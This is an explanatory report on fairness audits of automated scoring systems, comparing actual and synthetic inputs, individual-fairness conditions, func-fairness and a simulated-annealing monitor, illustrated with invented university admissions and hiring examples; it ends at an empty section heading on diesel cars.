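# Actual and Synthetic Inputs in Fairness Audits

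## Fairness audits and the inputs they use

A fairness audit examines whether a decision-making system treats people, or groups of people, equitably. Lenders, employers, universities and courts use software to score loan applicants, job candidates, students and defendants, and some laws now require audits of such software. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, distinguish three parties to an audit: the platform that runs the system, the users of the service, and the auditor, which may be a state regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users. The auditor learns about the system by looking at inputs and the resulting decisions. Those inputs can be cases the system has actually decided, cases the auditor has invented, or, in principle, every case the system could accept. The choice of inputs affects what the audit can show.

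### Auditing a black box

Most systems that score people belong to companies that do not publish how the systems work, so an outside auditor often has only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access would open up the whole system, including its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Outside-the-box access would add documents, training data and details of how the owner uses the system. Some access falls between these levels. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), for example, covers audits in which the auditor sees the system's decisions and sometimes its confidence in them, but never its parameters or training data.

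*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that an informative audit needs at least this much, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system can accept so many different inputs that nobody can fully understand it from inputs and outputs alone, so auditors use rules of thumb to pick inputs that seem relevant, and any bias in their choices affects the result.

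### An invented admissions system

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical university. A program gives each applicant for a computer science PhD a score that estimates how successful they will be as a student. It uses the position of the applicant's last university in an official subject ranking, their most recent grade average, and their result on a standardised subject test. An employee called Unica rejects everyone who scores below a fixed threshold, unless she finds something wrong with the scoring. She also has to watch for unfairness, and without a tool to help her she must check every case by hand.

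The example has a real precedent. In 2013 the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin began using a machine-learning system called GRADE in its PhD admissions, as Burke reported for Inside Higher Ed in 2020. Waters and Miikkulainen write in *GRADE* that the system used past admissions data to score each new applicant by how likely the committee was to admit them. It did not estimate how likely applicants were to succeed. The department dropped GRADE in early 2020. According to Texas Standard, the university said that changes in the data and software had made the system hard to maintain. Critics said that the department should never have used it.

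The *input domain* of a system is the set of all inputs it can accept. Biewer and colleagues give no scales for their three data points. If the ranking lists 500 universities, grade averages run from 0.00 to 4.00 in steps of 0.01, and test results are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the domain holds 500 × 401 × 101 inputs, or a little over 20 million. In the example, 4,096 people apply. Even if all their records differed, they would cover only about one in 5,000 possible inputs. A system that reads essays or CVs has a vastly larger domain than this one, which has only three short numbers per person.

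An *actual input* is an input that a user gives the system in real operation. A *synthetic input* is one that the auditor makes up for comparison or testing. A *plausible input* is one that could describe a real person, whether or not that person ever meets the system. Synthetic inputs may be plausible or not, as these records show (all three are illustrations, and assume that the programme takes only people who hold a degree):

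| University rank | Grade average | Test result | Kind of input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 3.60 | 82 | Actual: the record of Nadia, who applied this year |
| 70 | 3.52 | 78 | Synthetic and plausible: nobody with this record applied, but somebody could |
| 12 | 2.10 | 75 | Synthetic and implausible: the 12th-ranked university grants no degree to anyone with an average below 3.00 |

Each value in the last row is ordinary by itself, but the combination is impossible, and only someone who knows the university's rules would notice. The program will still return a score for it.

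Actual inputs nearly always describe a real person. The one exception Biewer and colleagues mention is a user testing the system, who may enter an entirely invented record.

### Fairness to groups and to individuals

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union lists sex, race, ethnic or social origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, among others. That article binds public bodies, while private companies fall under laws that cover only certain attributes in certain areas, such as employment. The admissions program takes no protected attribute as an input, but it may still discriminate, because other data can carry the same information. If students of one race mostly attend certain universities, a university's rank partly indicates race.

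*Group fairness* is the requirement that a chosen statistic be close to equal across groups. A common choice is demographic parity, which compares the rates at which two groups receive a positive decision. For a system f, an input X and groups A and B, Biswas and colleagues write it as

DP(f) = P(f(X) = 1 | X in A) − P(f(X) = 1 | X in B)

where f(X) = 1 stands for a positive decision. Suppose that 324 of 1,296 women and 868 of 2,800 men score above Unica's threshold. The rates are 25% and 31%, and the difference is −0.06. Whoever commissions the audit sets a tolerance; with a tolerance of 0.10 the system counts as fair, and with 0.05 it does not. The probabilities in the formula refer to the people whom the system serves, so the auditor's inputs have to represent those people. A large set of made-up records would give a precise figure for a made-up population.

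*Individual fairness* is the requirement that a system treat similar people similarly, which is close to Aristotle's rule of treating like cases alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*, partly because they found equal rates across groups too weak a protection. In one of their examples, a firm that knows auditors will count its minority interviewees invites enough of them to equalize the interview rates but takes little care to choose the strongest, so the best minority candidates still have no real chance.

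Conversely, a system can treat every similar pair of people alike and still select two groups at very different rates, if members of one group tend to differ from members of the other in the traits that count toward similarity. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition guarantees nearly equal rates only when the two groups, each taken as a whole, are close under the chosen measure of similarity.

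### Distance functions and the Lipschitz condition

To test individual fairness, an auditor needs to measure how similar two cases are. A *distance function* does this by taking two inputs, or two outputs, and returning a non-negative number. The distance from anything to itself is zero, and the order of the two items doesn't matter. The definition sets no other limits, so whoever picks the function decides who counts as similar to whom.

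The distance between two people can't be found by subtracting one record from another. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on medical risk models, gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who look quite different on paper but whose risk of a stroke might be much the same. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator would impose the distance function, or that a civil rights organisation would propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. They also admitted that justifying the availability of such a function was one of the hardest parts of their framework.

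Given the distances, individual fairness becomes an inequality. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz condition; it limits how fast the output of a function can change as the input changes. In the version that Biewer and colleagues use, a program P is fair if for all pairs of inputs x and y in its domain

D(P(x), P(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

where d is the distance between inputs, D is the distance between outputs, and L is a constant. In words, the output distance is at most L times the input distance.

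The original differs a little from this. Dwork and colleagues build the scale into d, so they have no separate L. Their x and y range over real individuals rather than what they call the "potentially huge set of all possible encodings of individuals". Their system gives each person a probability of each outcome rather than a fixed outcome. The probabilities matter for yes-or-no decisions, where a fixed threshold will always separate somebody just above it from somebody just below.

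Take Nadia's record (40, 3.60, 82) and the synthetic record (70, 3.52, 78). Let d be the average of the three differences, each divided by the length of its scale:

- ranking: 30 / 500 = 0.06
- grades: 0.08 / 4 = 0.02
- test: 4 / 100 = 0.04

The input distance is 0.04. Suppose the program gives Nadia a score of 0.71 and the synthetic record a score of 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1. The output distance is 0.13. With L = 2, the condition allows an output distance of up to 0.08, so this pair violates it. With L = 4, it allows up to 0.16, so the pair passes, and the result changes at L = 3.25.

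Whether the pair counts as a violation can also change with L held fixed. An auditor might think that university rank should not affect whether two applicants are similar, and average only the other two differences. The input distance then drops to 0.03. With L = 4, the largest allowed gap is now 0.12, so the pair is a violation even though the program and its scores have not changed.

A program that gives everybody the same score satisfies the inequality for any choice of d and L, so passing is no evidence that the scores are good. Baum, Biewer and colleagues point out in *Taming the AI Monster* that their own variant of the formula measures individual fairness but does not define it. It measures fairness only if the chosen distances suit the context.

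The condition covers about 205 trillion pairs of inputs over the whole admissions domain. Biewer and colleagues object to it partly because there are so many pairs and partly because many of the inputs describe no real person.

### People and their records

An input represents a person, and it can do so badly. "Similar inputs" therefore doesn't mean the same thing as "similar people", although this report has used the two interchangeably so far.

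Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, formalize this distinction. They call the qualities a decision should rest on the *construct space*, and the measurements that stand in for them the *observed space*. For example, a college might want to admit students for their grit, but it can't observe grit directly, so it uses a survey score. They define fairness in the construct space, where people with similar qualities should get similar outcomes. An auditor who sends inputs to a system works in the observed space, so the findings apply to people only if the measurements roughly preserve the distances between them in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "what you see is what you get" and show that nobody can guarantee fairness without it.

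Suppose that every pair of inputs in the admissions domain passes the Lipschitz condition with L = 4 and the original three-part distance. Tomas is as able as Nadia and has the same grades from the same university, but he sat the test in his third language and got 58, while she got 82. His record is at distance 0.08 from hers, so the condition allows their scores from the program to differ by up to 0.32. The program gives him 0.50. If Unica's threshold is 0.60, only Nadia goes through. More test inputs would not help, because Tomas's record already understated his ability before the program ran.

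In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns argues that the supposed conflict between the two kinds of fairness also comes from disagreement about how far to trust the records. Someone who thinks the measured features reflect people accurately can accept the distances between records as they are, and can also accept different outcomes for groups whose records differ. Someone who thinks discrimination has skewed the records has reason to correct for it, either by adjusting the distances or by comparing groups. Either kind of measure can therefore express either view of the records.

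There is good evidence that records can be less informative about some groups than others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit reports on 50 million US consumers to study how well a widely used credit score predicts default. Among mortgage applicants, the fit was 7% to 9% lower for those from minorities or with low incomes. Training a separate scoring model for each group barely narrowed the gap. About half of it came from what was in the files. For example, disadvantaged applicants more often had few past loans or a short credit history. Using a simulation of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in approval rates by up to half. An auditor who compared the scoring model's results on similar files could find nothing wrong with it.

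Biewer and colleagues accept this limit for their own method. They say that unfairness can enter a decision from the world, the input data, the system, a person's reading of the output or that person's final choice, and that comparing inputs and outputs detects only what the system adds. The comparison can therefore find unfairness in a system even when the final decision is fair. They imagine a program that marks down a job applicant with an outstanding CV because of age. The employer fairly rejects the applicant because it knows that the applicant forged a diploma. The program is still unfair, and it could mark down another applicant of the same age whose diploma is genuine.

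## Why an audit should judge the treatment of actual inputs

The Lipschitz condition applies to every pair of inputs in the domain. Biewer and colleagues argue that a system in use should instead be judged by whether it is unfair to the people it actually scores.

### Narrowing the domain

Biewer and colleagues narrow the domain to relevant inputs in two steps. First, they doubt that every input could represent a real person. If the admissions program treats two applicants who could not exist inconsistently, nobody suffers, and they call such unfairness "largely irrelevant in practice". They then set aside most of the plausible inputs too, because a record may describe somebody who could exist but never applies. They say that unfair treatment the program would have given that person is a threat but not necessarily a harm. In the admissions example, the audit should therefore judge how the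 program treats the 4,096 applicants.

An auditor can agree to remove implausible inputs without agreeing to remove plausible people who never apply. The first step requires knowledge of the world, such as which universities award which grades, while the second requires a moral judgement about threats. An auditor who rejects that judgement will want the program to treat every plausible record fairly, regardless of who applies.

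The criticism applies less to the original condition, which Dwork and colleagues stated for real individuals only. But John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) use the wider version in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, where an input is valid if each feature lies within its own range. By that rule, the impossible record from the 12th-ranked university is valid because each of its numbers is in range.

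Plausibility also comes in degrees. One of the violations that John and colleagues found was in a model that predicts income. For a married 60-year-old professional who works eight hours a week, the model predicted an income of at least $50,000 when his race was "White" and less when it was "Other". Few such men exist, but some probably do.

### Threats and harms

Biewer and colleagues take the distinction between a threat and a harm from the philosopher Rowe. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022), Rowe argues that a risk cannot interfere with anybody's interests and so is not a harm in itself. The dispute is about "pure" risks, which never lead to the harm and are unknown to the people exposed to them. Someone whom the admissions program would mark down, but who never applies and never hears about it, faces at most a pure risk.

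In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson sets out and replies to Rowe's cases. In one case, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who does not notice, and pulls the trigger. She believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank. Rowe says the risk existed only in Beth's mind, so it did not set back any of Adam's interests. In another case, a lottery machine with twenty balls will fire a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. Rowe imagines a perfect predictor who knows, once the machine starts, that number 13 will not come up. Someone looking after Adam's interests who had heard the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, which suggests that the risk does not harm Adam.

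Stefánsson answers that the result depends on what a probability is. He takes a probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts. On this view, a risk is a fact about the world, and it can set back a person's interest in safety without their knowledge. If a perfect predictor is certain that number 13 will not come up, the probability is zero and the case contains no risk. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, also rejects what he calls the dominant view and argues that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm.

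The argument about audits doesn't depend on Rowe being right on every point. Biewer and colleagues claim only that a threat is not necessarily a harm, and Rowe allows that imposing a risk may be wrong. If Stefánsson is right, a biased program may harm people who had a real chance of applying but never did, and an auditor would have a reason to consider them too. Impossible applicants would still not count, because nobody bears the risk.

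### Too many inputs to check

Biewer and colleagues' other complaint, which they call *monitorability*, is that checking one applicant against the Lipschitz condition while the system is running might require comparing that applicant with every other input. The input domain can be arbitrarily large. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) lists the numbers of records and possible inputs for eight datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness. The table shows four of them, with the time an auditor would need to send every possible input to a system that answers a million queries a second.

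| Dataset | Records available | Possible inputs | Time to query them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law School | 20,708 | 9.20 million | 9 seconds |
| Adult | 45,222 | 4.81 billion | 80 minutes |
| Credit | 30,000 | 2.01 trillion | 23 days |
| KDD | 284,556 | 4.13 quadrillion | 131 years |

The KDD records have only 19 features. An outside auditor also probably couldn't make a million queries a second. At one query a second, even the Law School domain would take 106 days to cover.

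These times cover the queries alone. The Law School inputs form about 42 trillion pairs, and comparing a million pairs a second would take another 16 months. Some conditions allow a shortcut. In the admissions example, the input distance adds up along a path of single steps, from one rank, grade or mark to the next. If the output distance is the plain difference between scores and no single step breaks the Lipschitz condition, no pair further apart can break it either. The auditor could therefore compare only neighbouring inputs, which reduces 205 trillion pairs to about 60 million, but would still have to query every input. The shortcut can also fail if the allowed output gap is not a fixed multiple of the input distance.

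When a feature is continuous, an auditor cannot list every possible input. Biewer and colleagues describe a hypothetical hiring system that takes five marks, each of which can be any real number from 0 to 1. Testing every combination in steps of 0.01 would take about 10.5 billion queries and could still miss a jump in the score between, for example, 0.19 and 0.20. To rule out such a jump, the auditor would need to know how fast the output can change, and black-box access does not provide that. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, but the usual 64-bit format still has about 4.6 quintillion values between 0 and 1 for each mark.

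The problem is worse for free text. The number of possible 500-character statements using only 26 letters and the space has 716 digits, and if the system sets no limit on length, the number is infinite. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so a random sample would contain almost nothing an applicant might write. An auditor can't filter out the gibberish with a range check, as they could for grades, and also needs a way to measure how similar two statements are.

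The number of people who apply is always finite, however large the domain.

### Func-fairness

Biewer and colleagues build these points into a requirement they call *func-fairness*. It starts from a *fairness contract*, which consists of an input distance d, an output distance D and a function f that gives the largest output gap allowed for each input distance. Let I be a set of actual inputs. A program P is func-fair for I under the contract if

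D(P(x), P(y)) ≤ f(d(x, y)) for every x in I and every y in the input domain.

They assume that P always gives the same output for the same input. If f multiplies the distance by a constant L and I contains the whole domain, func-fairness becomes the Lipschitz condition. Other choices of f allow limits that are not proportional to the distance.

In the formula, the input x is the record of somebody the system has scored. The input y is a comparator and can be any record, even one that belongs to nobody. If two synthetic records break the limit with each other but neither breaks it with an actual record, the program is still func-fair for I.

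Func-fairness comes from earlier work on "software doping", in which a manufacturer hides a function that works against the user's interests. In the diesel emissions scandal, cars cleaned their exhaust properly during the official test and less well on the road. Researchers responded by comparing a car's behaviour on the official test, which served as the standard, with its behaviour on similar drives. No applicant is the standard for judging the others, so Biewer and colleagues replace the official test with the set of applicants, I. They keep I out of the contract because the rules should not be made to fit particular people.

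Suppose f allows two scores to differ by at most twice the distance between their inputs. Nadia's record and the synthetic one from earlier break that limit, so the program is not func-fair for any set of applicants that includes her. Unica still has to work out which score is wrong and whether Nadia has gained or lost, because the inequality does not show either. Nadia's score may be too high, or the synthetic record's score may be too low.

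Limiting I to the applicants does not limit the comparators. With 4,096 applicants, the requirement still covers about 83 billion pairs, and the auditor would still have to query all 20 million inputs to be certain that it holds. Biewer and colleagues instead have a program search for the comparator that gives the worst result, which can establish a violation but cannot rule one out.

### Why comparators may be synthetic

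Unica wants to find any unfairness of the system towards an applicant, not only unfairness relative to someone else who happened to apply. Baum and colleagues therefore reject comparing the applicants with one another, although it might seem simpler. Unica can't expect another applicant to have the exact record needed to reveal the unfairness.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the program marks Leila down because of her university, and that only 200 records in the domain would reveal this when compared with hers. If the other 4,095 applicants were spread evenly over the domain, the chance that at least one of them had such a record would be 4%. Real applicants cluster, so the chance would be higher for a person with a common record and lower for a person with an unusual one. Comparing only actual applicants would therefore protect people with unusual records the least.

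Ideally, an auditor would compare Leila with all plausible inputs, but nobody has a list of those. Comparing her only with other applicants *under-approximates* that set, because it leaves out nearly everyone who could have applied. Comparing her with the whole domain *over-approximates* it, because it includes impossible people. Biewer and colleagues prefer the over-approximation because Unica can examine a case only if she receives an alarm. Some alarms will be false, but they expect that a competent person will usually notice that the comparator is implausible.

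False alarms can look convincing. Suppose Ravi comes from the 12th-ranked university with an average of 3.02 and a test result of 75, and the program gives him 0.66. An otherwise identical record with an average of 2.98 gets 0.40. Even if the allowed gap is four times the input distance, this pair exceeds it about twentyfold. But the university grants no degree below 3.00, so nobody can have the second record, and its score may be arbitrary. Unica can dismiss the alarm only if she knows the rule. Even then, she can't clear the program, because the search returns only the worst pair it has found, and a pair with an impossible record can displace a plausible pair that also reveals a violation.

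People may not do this reliably. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act relies on people to oversee high-risk systems, and that people have done such work poorly. Staff may also lack some of the knowledge they need. In a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the managers who see warnings about individual applicants are trained to judge applicants, while separate compliance officers are trained in fairness. Unica has to catch both impossible CVs and signs of discrimination, but a manager might miss the discrimination and a compliance officer might miss the impossible CV.

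*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an online experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness helped people who worked with AI recommendations to decide more fairly. The researchers simulated the recommendations and explanations to control the bias, and they accept that this limits what the experiment shows about real systems. Biewer and colleagues planned user studies of their method but described its use in admissions only as a toy example. In *FairMon* (2026), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues write that monitoring can in principle support human oversight, but that the available tools have critical shortcomings for this purpose.

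An auditor could reduce the number of false alarms by excluding impossible records. John and colleagues suggest adding constraints based on knowledge of the subject to their own method. One such constraint would be a rule about the minimum average at the 12th-ranked university. But a rule may also exclude people who are merely rare, so Du and Chen do not assume any constraints on protected attributes. For example, some talented students finish university very young, and a rule that treated young graduates as impossible would discriminate against them.

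### Which pairs each requirement covers

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, go further than Biewer and colleagues and compare actual inputs only with other actual inputs. They argue that a system with unfair pairs somewhere in its domain may still be acceptable if those pairs never appear in use. That gives three possible requirements, which differ in the pairs they cover:

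| Pairs covered | Requirement | Number of pairs in the admissions example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All inputs with all inputs | Whole-domain condition, such as the Lipschitz condition | 205 trillion |
| Actual inputs with all inputs | Func-fairness | 83 billion |
| Actual inputs with actual inputs | Runtime requirement | 8.4 million |

If the distances and the limit stay the same, a program that meets the whole-domain condition is func-fair for any set of applicants, and a program that is func-fair for a set of applicants also meets the runtime requirement for them. Neither implication works in reverse. If Leila has no close neighbour among this year's applicants, the program can meet the runtime requirement and still fail func-fairness because of a synthetic comparator. A program can also be func-fair for everybody who applied but violate the whole-domain condition on two records that nobody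 submitted.

If two actual applicants break the limit, the program fails all three requirements. An auditor who finds such a pair can therefore show that the program is unfair by this measure without searching the rest of the domain.

### Objections

Before launch, a system has no actual inputs, so the set I is empty. Every program is func-fair for an empty set, however badly it would treat people. To get a meaningful result, a developer has to put something else into the set, such as records of applicants from earlier years. Biewer and colleagues suggest that developers and regulators could use their method in a controlled environment, with test records as the actual inputs. Baum and colleagues also see a role for it before a system goes on the market, during its use, and when a provider has to correct a fault later. But a result obtained before launch is about the records the developer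 chose. If next year's applicants come from universities that don't appear in those records, the test may reveal little about how the program will treat them.

The same problem arises each time new people apply. Adding an applicant to I adds comparisons, so a program that was func-fair for last year's applicants can fail with this year's. The best reply is that the check runs again for each new applicant before Unica makes her decision, so she can correct an unfair score in time. Biewer and colleagues also propose keeping a log of the results. With enough varied cases, an auditor could use the log to make statistical statements about the whole system and find groups that it treats unfairly more often. This reply works for a monitor that runs continuously, but it helps much less when an auditor visits once a year and has to vouch for the months in between.

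Unfairness may also keep people from applying. If graduates of one university hear that the program marks them down, they may decide not to waste the application fee, so their records never become actual inputs. The program could then pass the audit because the people it would have treated worst did not apply. Rowe's argument does not defend the program here, because these people know about the risk, so it is not a pure one, and they have already lost the chance of a place. An auditor can add records of likely applicants from that university to I. The formula works for any set of inputs, although the result will no longer cover only people whom the program has scored. To find out how many people stayed away, the auditor needs evidence from outside the program, such as a comparison of the applicants with everybody who was eligible.

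Engineers may object that a fault is worth finding wherever it appears. A trained model uses the same parameters for all inputs, so a violation between two impossible records may have a cause that also affects real people. Two studies provide evidence for this. Du and Chen retrained models on synthetic cases their method generated and report that the models became more robust to bias in nearly all the settings they tried. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained for robustness before deployment also had far fewer violations on the inputs they received in use, though a considerable number remained.

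Biewer and colleagues can accept all of this. If the fault affects an actual applicant by more than the contract allows, that applicant's record will violate func-fairness with some comparator, and the auditor can look for the violation there. A violation between two invented records therefore does not establish by itself that the program has treated anyone unfairly. A developer who finds one should treat it as a lead, fix the cause if possible, and check the real applicants whose records are similar.

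## Searching for a synthetic counterpart to each actual person

Biewer and colleagues call their search program FairnessMonitor. For each applicant, it searches for the comparator that makes the system's treatment appear most unfair. It needs only black-box access and has to finish before Unica makes her decision.

### The fairness score

The monitor needs a number that shows how bad each comparator is. For an actual input x and a synthetic input y, the *fairness score* is

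F(x, y) = f(d(x, y)) − D(P(x), P(y))

This is the output gap that the contract allows minus the gap observed. A negative score is a violation.

Biewer and colleagues illustrate the contract with their hypothetical hiring system, which uses five marks covering education, experience, personality, mental ability and skills. The system turns each mark into a subscore of at most 0.2 and adds the subscores. The input distance is the square root of the average squared difference between two applicants' marks. The output distance is the difference between their total scores.

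John has a skill mark of 0.20 and a mark of 0.50 for everything else. Synthia is a synthetic applicant with the same marks, except that her skill mark is 0.19. The job requires a minimum level of skill, so the skill subscore jumps from 0.02 for Synthia to 0.05 for John.

- John's total: 4 × 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.53
- Synthia's total: 4 × 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.50
- output distance: 0.03
- input distance: √(0.01² / 5) ≈ 0.0045

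Biewer and colleagues consider small jumps like this normal and fair. They then alter the system so that the skill subscore jumps much more, at a skill mark of 0.13. John now gets 0.19 for his skills and 0.67 in total. Synclair, who differs from him only in her skill mark of 0.13, gets 0.01 for skills and 0.49 in total. Their input distance is 0.0313, and their output distance is 0.18. Biewer and colleagues assume that this jump is unfair, because such a small difference in skill should not matter so much.

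No Lipschitz constant permits the small jump between John and Synthia while ruling out the large one between John and Synclair. The small jump changes the output by about 6.7 times the input distance, and the large one by only about 5.8 times. The lowest constant that permits the small jump, 6.7, therefore also allows the outputs for John and Synclair to differ by up to 0.21.

In a fairness contract, f can set a different limit for each range of distances. The example uses this one:

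| Input distance d | Output gap allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.001 + 8d |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.1 | 0.001 + 4d |
| Above 0.1, up to 1 | 0.001 + 2d |

John and Synthia are allowed to differ by up to 0.037 and actually differ by 0.03, so their fairness score is 0.037 − 0.03 = 0.007 and the pair passes. John and Synclair are allowed to differ by up to 0.126 but actually differ by 0.18, so their score is 0.126 − 0.18 = −0.054, which is a violation.

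The function f also determines how much each comparator counts, based on its distance from the applicant. An output gap of 0.18 gives a fairness score of −0.143 at Synthia's distance from John, −0.054 at Synclair's distance, and +0.221 at a distance of 0.2. Beyond a distance of about 0.5, the contract allows a gap of more than 1. Two scores can't differ by that much, so comparators that far away can never produce a violation.

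Under this f, the allowed gap drops from 0.081 to 0.041 as the distance passes 0.01, and from 0.401 to 0.201 as it passes 0.1. It can therefore allow a larger gap between two nearly identical applicants than between two who are slightly less alike, which would be hard to justify to either of them. Biewer and colleagues chose the function purely for illustration and say that a real one should be more sophisticated. A smooth curve that is steep at first and then flattens would separate the same two pairs without any drops. For example, if f were half the square root of the distance, it would allow a gap of 0.033 for Synthia and 0.088 for Synclair.

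### How the search works

Suppose that John has applied and the employer uses the altered system. FairnessMonitor goes through these steps:

1. It takes John's own record as the first synthetic input. The distance is zero and the outputs are equal, so the fairness score is f(0), or 0.001.
2. A rule called the *proposal scheme* changes the current synthetic record to make a new one.
3. The monitor sends the new record to the system and computes its fairness score with John.
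4. If this is the lowest score so far, the monitor stores it together with the record.
5. The monitor decides whether to continue from the new record or stay at the current one. If the new score is no higher, it moves. If the new score is higher, it moves with probability exp(−β × the rise in score), where β is a positive number that the auditor sets.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the time runs out, and then returns the lowest score with the pair of records that produced it.

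For example, the first proposal might lower the skill mark from 0.20 to 0.18. Suppose the system gives this record the same total as John, 0.67. The input distance is 0.0089, so the contract allows a gap of 0.073. The observed gap is zero, so the fairness score is 0.073, which is 0.072 higher than before. If β is 10, the probability of moving is exp(−10 × 0.072), or 0.49. The monitor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.31, which is below 0.49, so it moves. If the next proposal is Synclair's record, the score falls to −0.054, and the monitor moves and stores the pair.

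The monitor sometimes moves to a higher score because otherwise it could get stuck. Where the system's output is flat, moving away from John increases the allowed gap and leaves the observed gap at zero, so the fairness score rises. John's own record is therefore a low point, and a search that moved only to lower scores would stay there unless a single proposal landed beyond the jump. A large β has almost the same effect. If β were 100, the monitor would accept the first move in the example less than once in a thousand tries. The auditor can change β during the search, which is called simulated annealing.

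Biewer and colleagues leave the proposal scheme and β open, and both affect what the monitor finds. A scheme that changes the marks in very small steps may take a long time to reach a jump, while one with large steps may miss unfairness close to the applicant. They plan to compare simulated annealing with other search methods.

FairnessMonitor can also take a set of applicants at once. It compares each synthetic record with all of them and returns only the worst pair. That could suit a regulator who wants to know whether the system is func-fair for the set, but Unica needs a result for each applicant, so she would run a separate search for each one.

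The search may not be worth running on her small system. At 3,000 steps for each of 4,096 applicants, it would send about 12 million queries. Just over 20 million would cover the entire domain. The university could then check each applicant against a stored table of all the scores and be certain of the result until somebody changed the system. The search makes more sense when a complete table is impossible, as it is for the hiring system, which uses five continuous marks.

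### What a positive or negative score proves

If the system always gives the same output for the same input, a negative score proves that it is not func-fair for the applicants in the set. The monitor has found a specific pair of inputs that breaks the limit, and anyone with access to the system can confirm this by submitting both again. If the outputs are partly random, a single negative score could be due to chance.

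The proof also concerns only the contract. Baum and colleagues consider it discrimination to treat similar cases differently without a good reason, but they do not think a formula can capture most of what counts as a good reason. They therefore treat unfairness under the contract as a useful indication of discrimination and leave the judgement to a person.

A positive score does not prove that the system is fair, because the monitor may have run out of time before finding a violation. In the earlier example, only 200 of the 20 million records would reveal that the program marks Leila down. If the monitor tried 3,000 records at random, it would have about a 3% chance of hitting one of them. A search that stays near Leila has better odds, because distant records rarely count against the program. But if the unfairness is a sudden jump in otherwise flat scores, the monitor cannot tell from the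 fairness score which way to search until it has already crossed the jump.

With the contract in the hiring example, a positive result shows very little about how far the worst-treated applicant is from being treated unfairly, although Biewer and colleagues say that it still shows this distance. The search starts from the applicant's own record, which has a fairness score of 0.001, so the lowest score can never exceed 0.001. John and Synthia have a score of 0.007 in the original hiring system, so the monitor would discard Synthia and keep John's own record as the worst comparator.

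This matters for the program that Unica would use, which Biewer and colleagues call FairnessAwareSystem. It combines the scoring system with FairnessMonitor. For each applicant, it returns the system's score, the synthetic counterpart with its own score, and a normalised fairness score, which is the fairness score divided by the allowed gap. A normalised score of 1 means "as fair as possible", 0 means the gap is exactly at the limit, and −n means the gap is n + 1 times the limit. John and Synclair get −0.43 because their gap is 1.43 times what the contract allows.

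In the original hiring system, if the search finds nothing below 0.001, John's normalised score is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, the best possible result, even though his score with Synthia, 0.18 after normalisation, is much closer to the limit. The programmers could avoid this by searching for the lowest normalised score directly. An applicant's own record would then have the highest possible value, so almost any other record would replace it.

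Biewer and colleagues warn against designing the tool so that a search that finds no violation looks like proof that the system is fair to an applicant. People who believed this would trust the system too much. A result of 1, with the applicant's own record as the counterpart, could easily look like such proof.

### Three alarms in an invented admissions round

In an invented story, Biewer and colleagues show how Unica might use the results. Of the 4,096 applicants, three get a negative fairness score: Alexa, Eugene and another applicant called John.

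The program gives Alexa a low score, so she would be rejected. Her synthetic counterpart, Syntbad, scores high enough to pass. Unica finds that the two records differ only in the university, and that Syntbad's is ranked one place below Alexa's. She then learns that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, while most at Syntbad's are not, so Unica has found an unfair score and possible racial discrimination.

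John has an average score, while his counterpart, also called Synclair, scores much lower. John attended a notorious online university, has a grade average of 1.8 and got 13% in the test. Unica concludes that the program overrated him and rejects him. Eugene has a top score, and his counterpart Syna has an average one. Unica suspects that Eugene's score is too high, but he would have gone through anyway, so she changes nothing.

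Interpreting each of these alarms takes information that the monitor cannot supply. Alexa's record does not show who attends her university, so Unica has to think to look it up. Even then, two neighbouring universities can differ in many other ways, and one pair of records cannot show which difference affected the score. Unica could get better evidence by sending the program a series of records that differ only in the university and checking whether the program also marks down other universities with many students of colour.

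The story also shows that an alarm can harm the applicant it concerns. John would have gone on to the next stage if the monitor had not flagged his score. Rejecting him may be right, but the monitor then works partly as a second check on weak applicants. That check would itself be unfair if the search found a counterpart for John but missed one for another applicant whom the program had overrated just as much.

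Biewer and colleagues say that the unfairness has no effect on Eugene, but it might affect other people. If the programme has a limited number of places and the score still counts in the next round, his undeserved top score could keep somebody else from getting a place. An audit that considers only the effect on the applicant in each alarm would miss this.

Three alarms are few enough for Unica to examine one by one. If there were many alarms, or if they formed a worrying pattern, Biewer and colleagues would have her make sure nobody uses the program until she knows the cause. The university might then drop the program or stop using it for certain groups of applicants. Biewer and colleagues do not say how many alarms would be too many.

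### Tests on diesel cars

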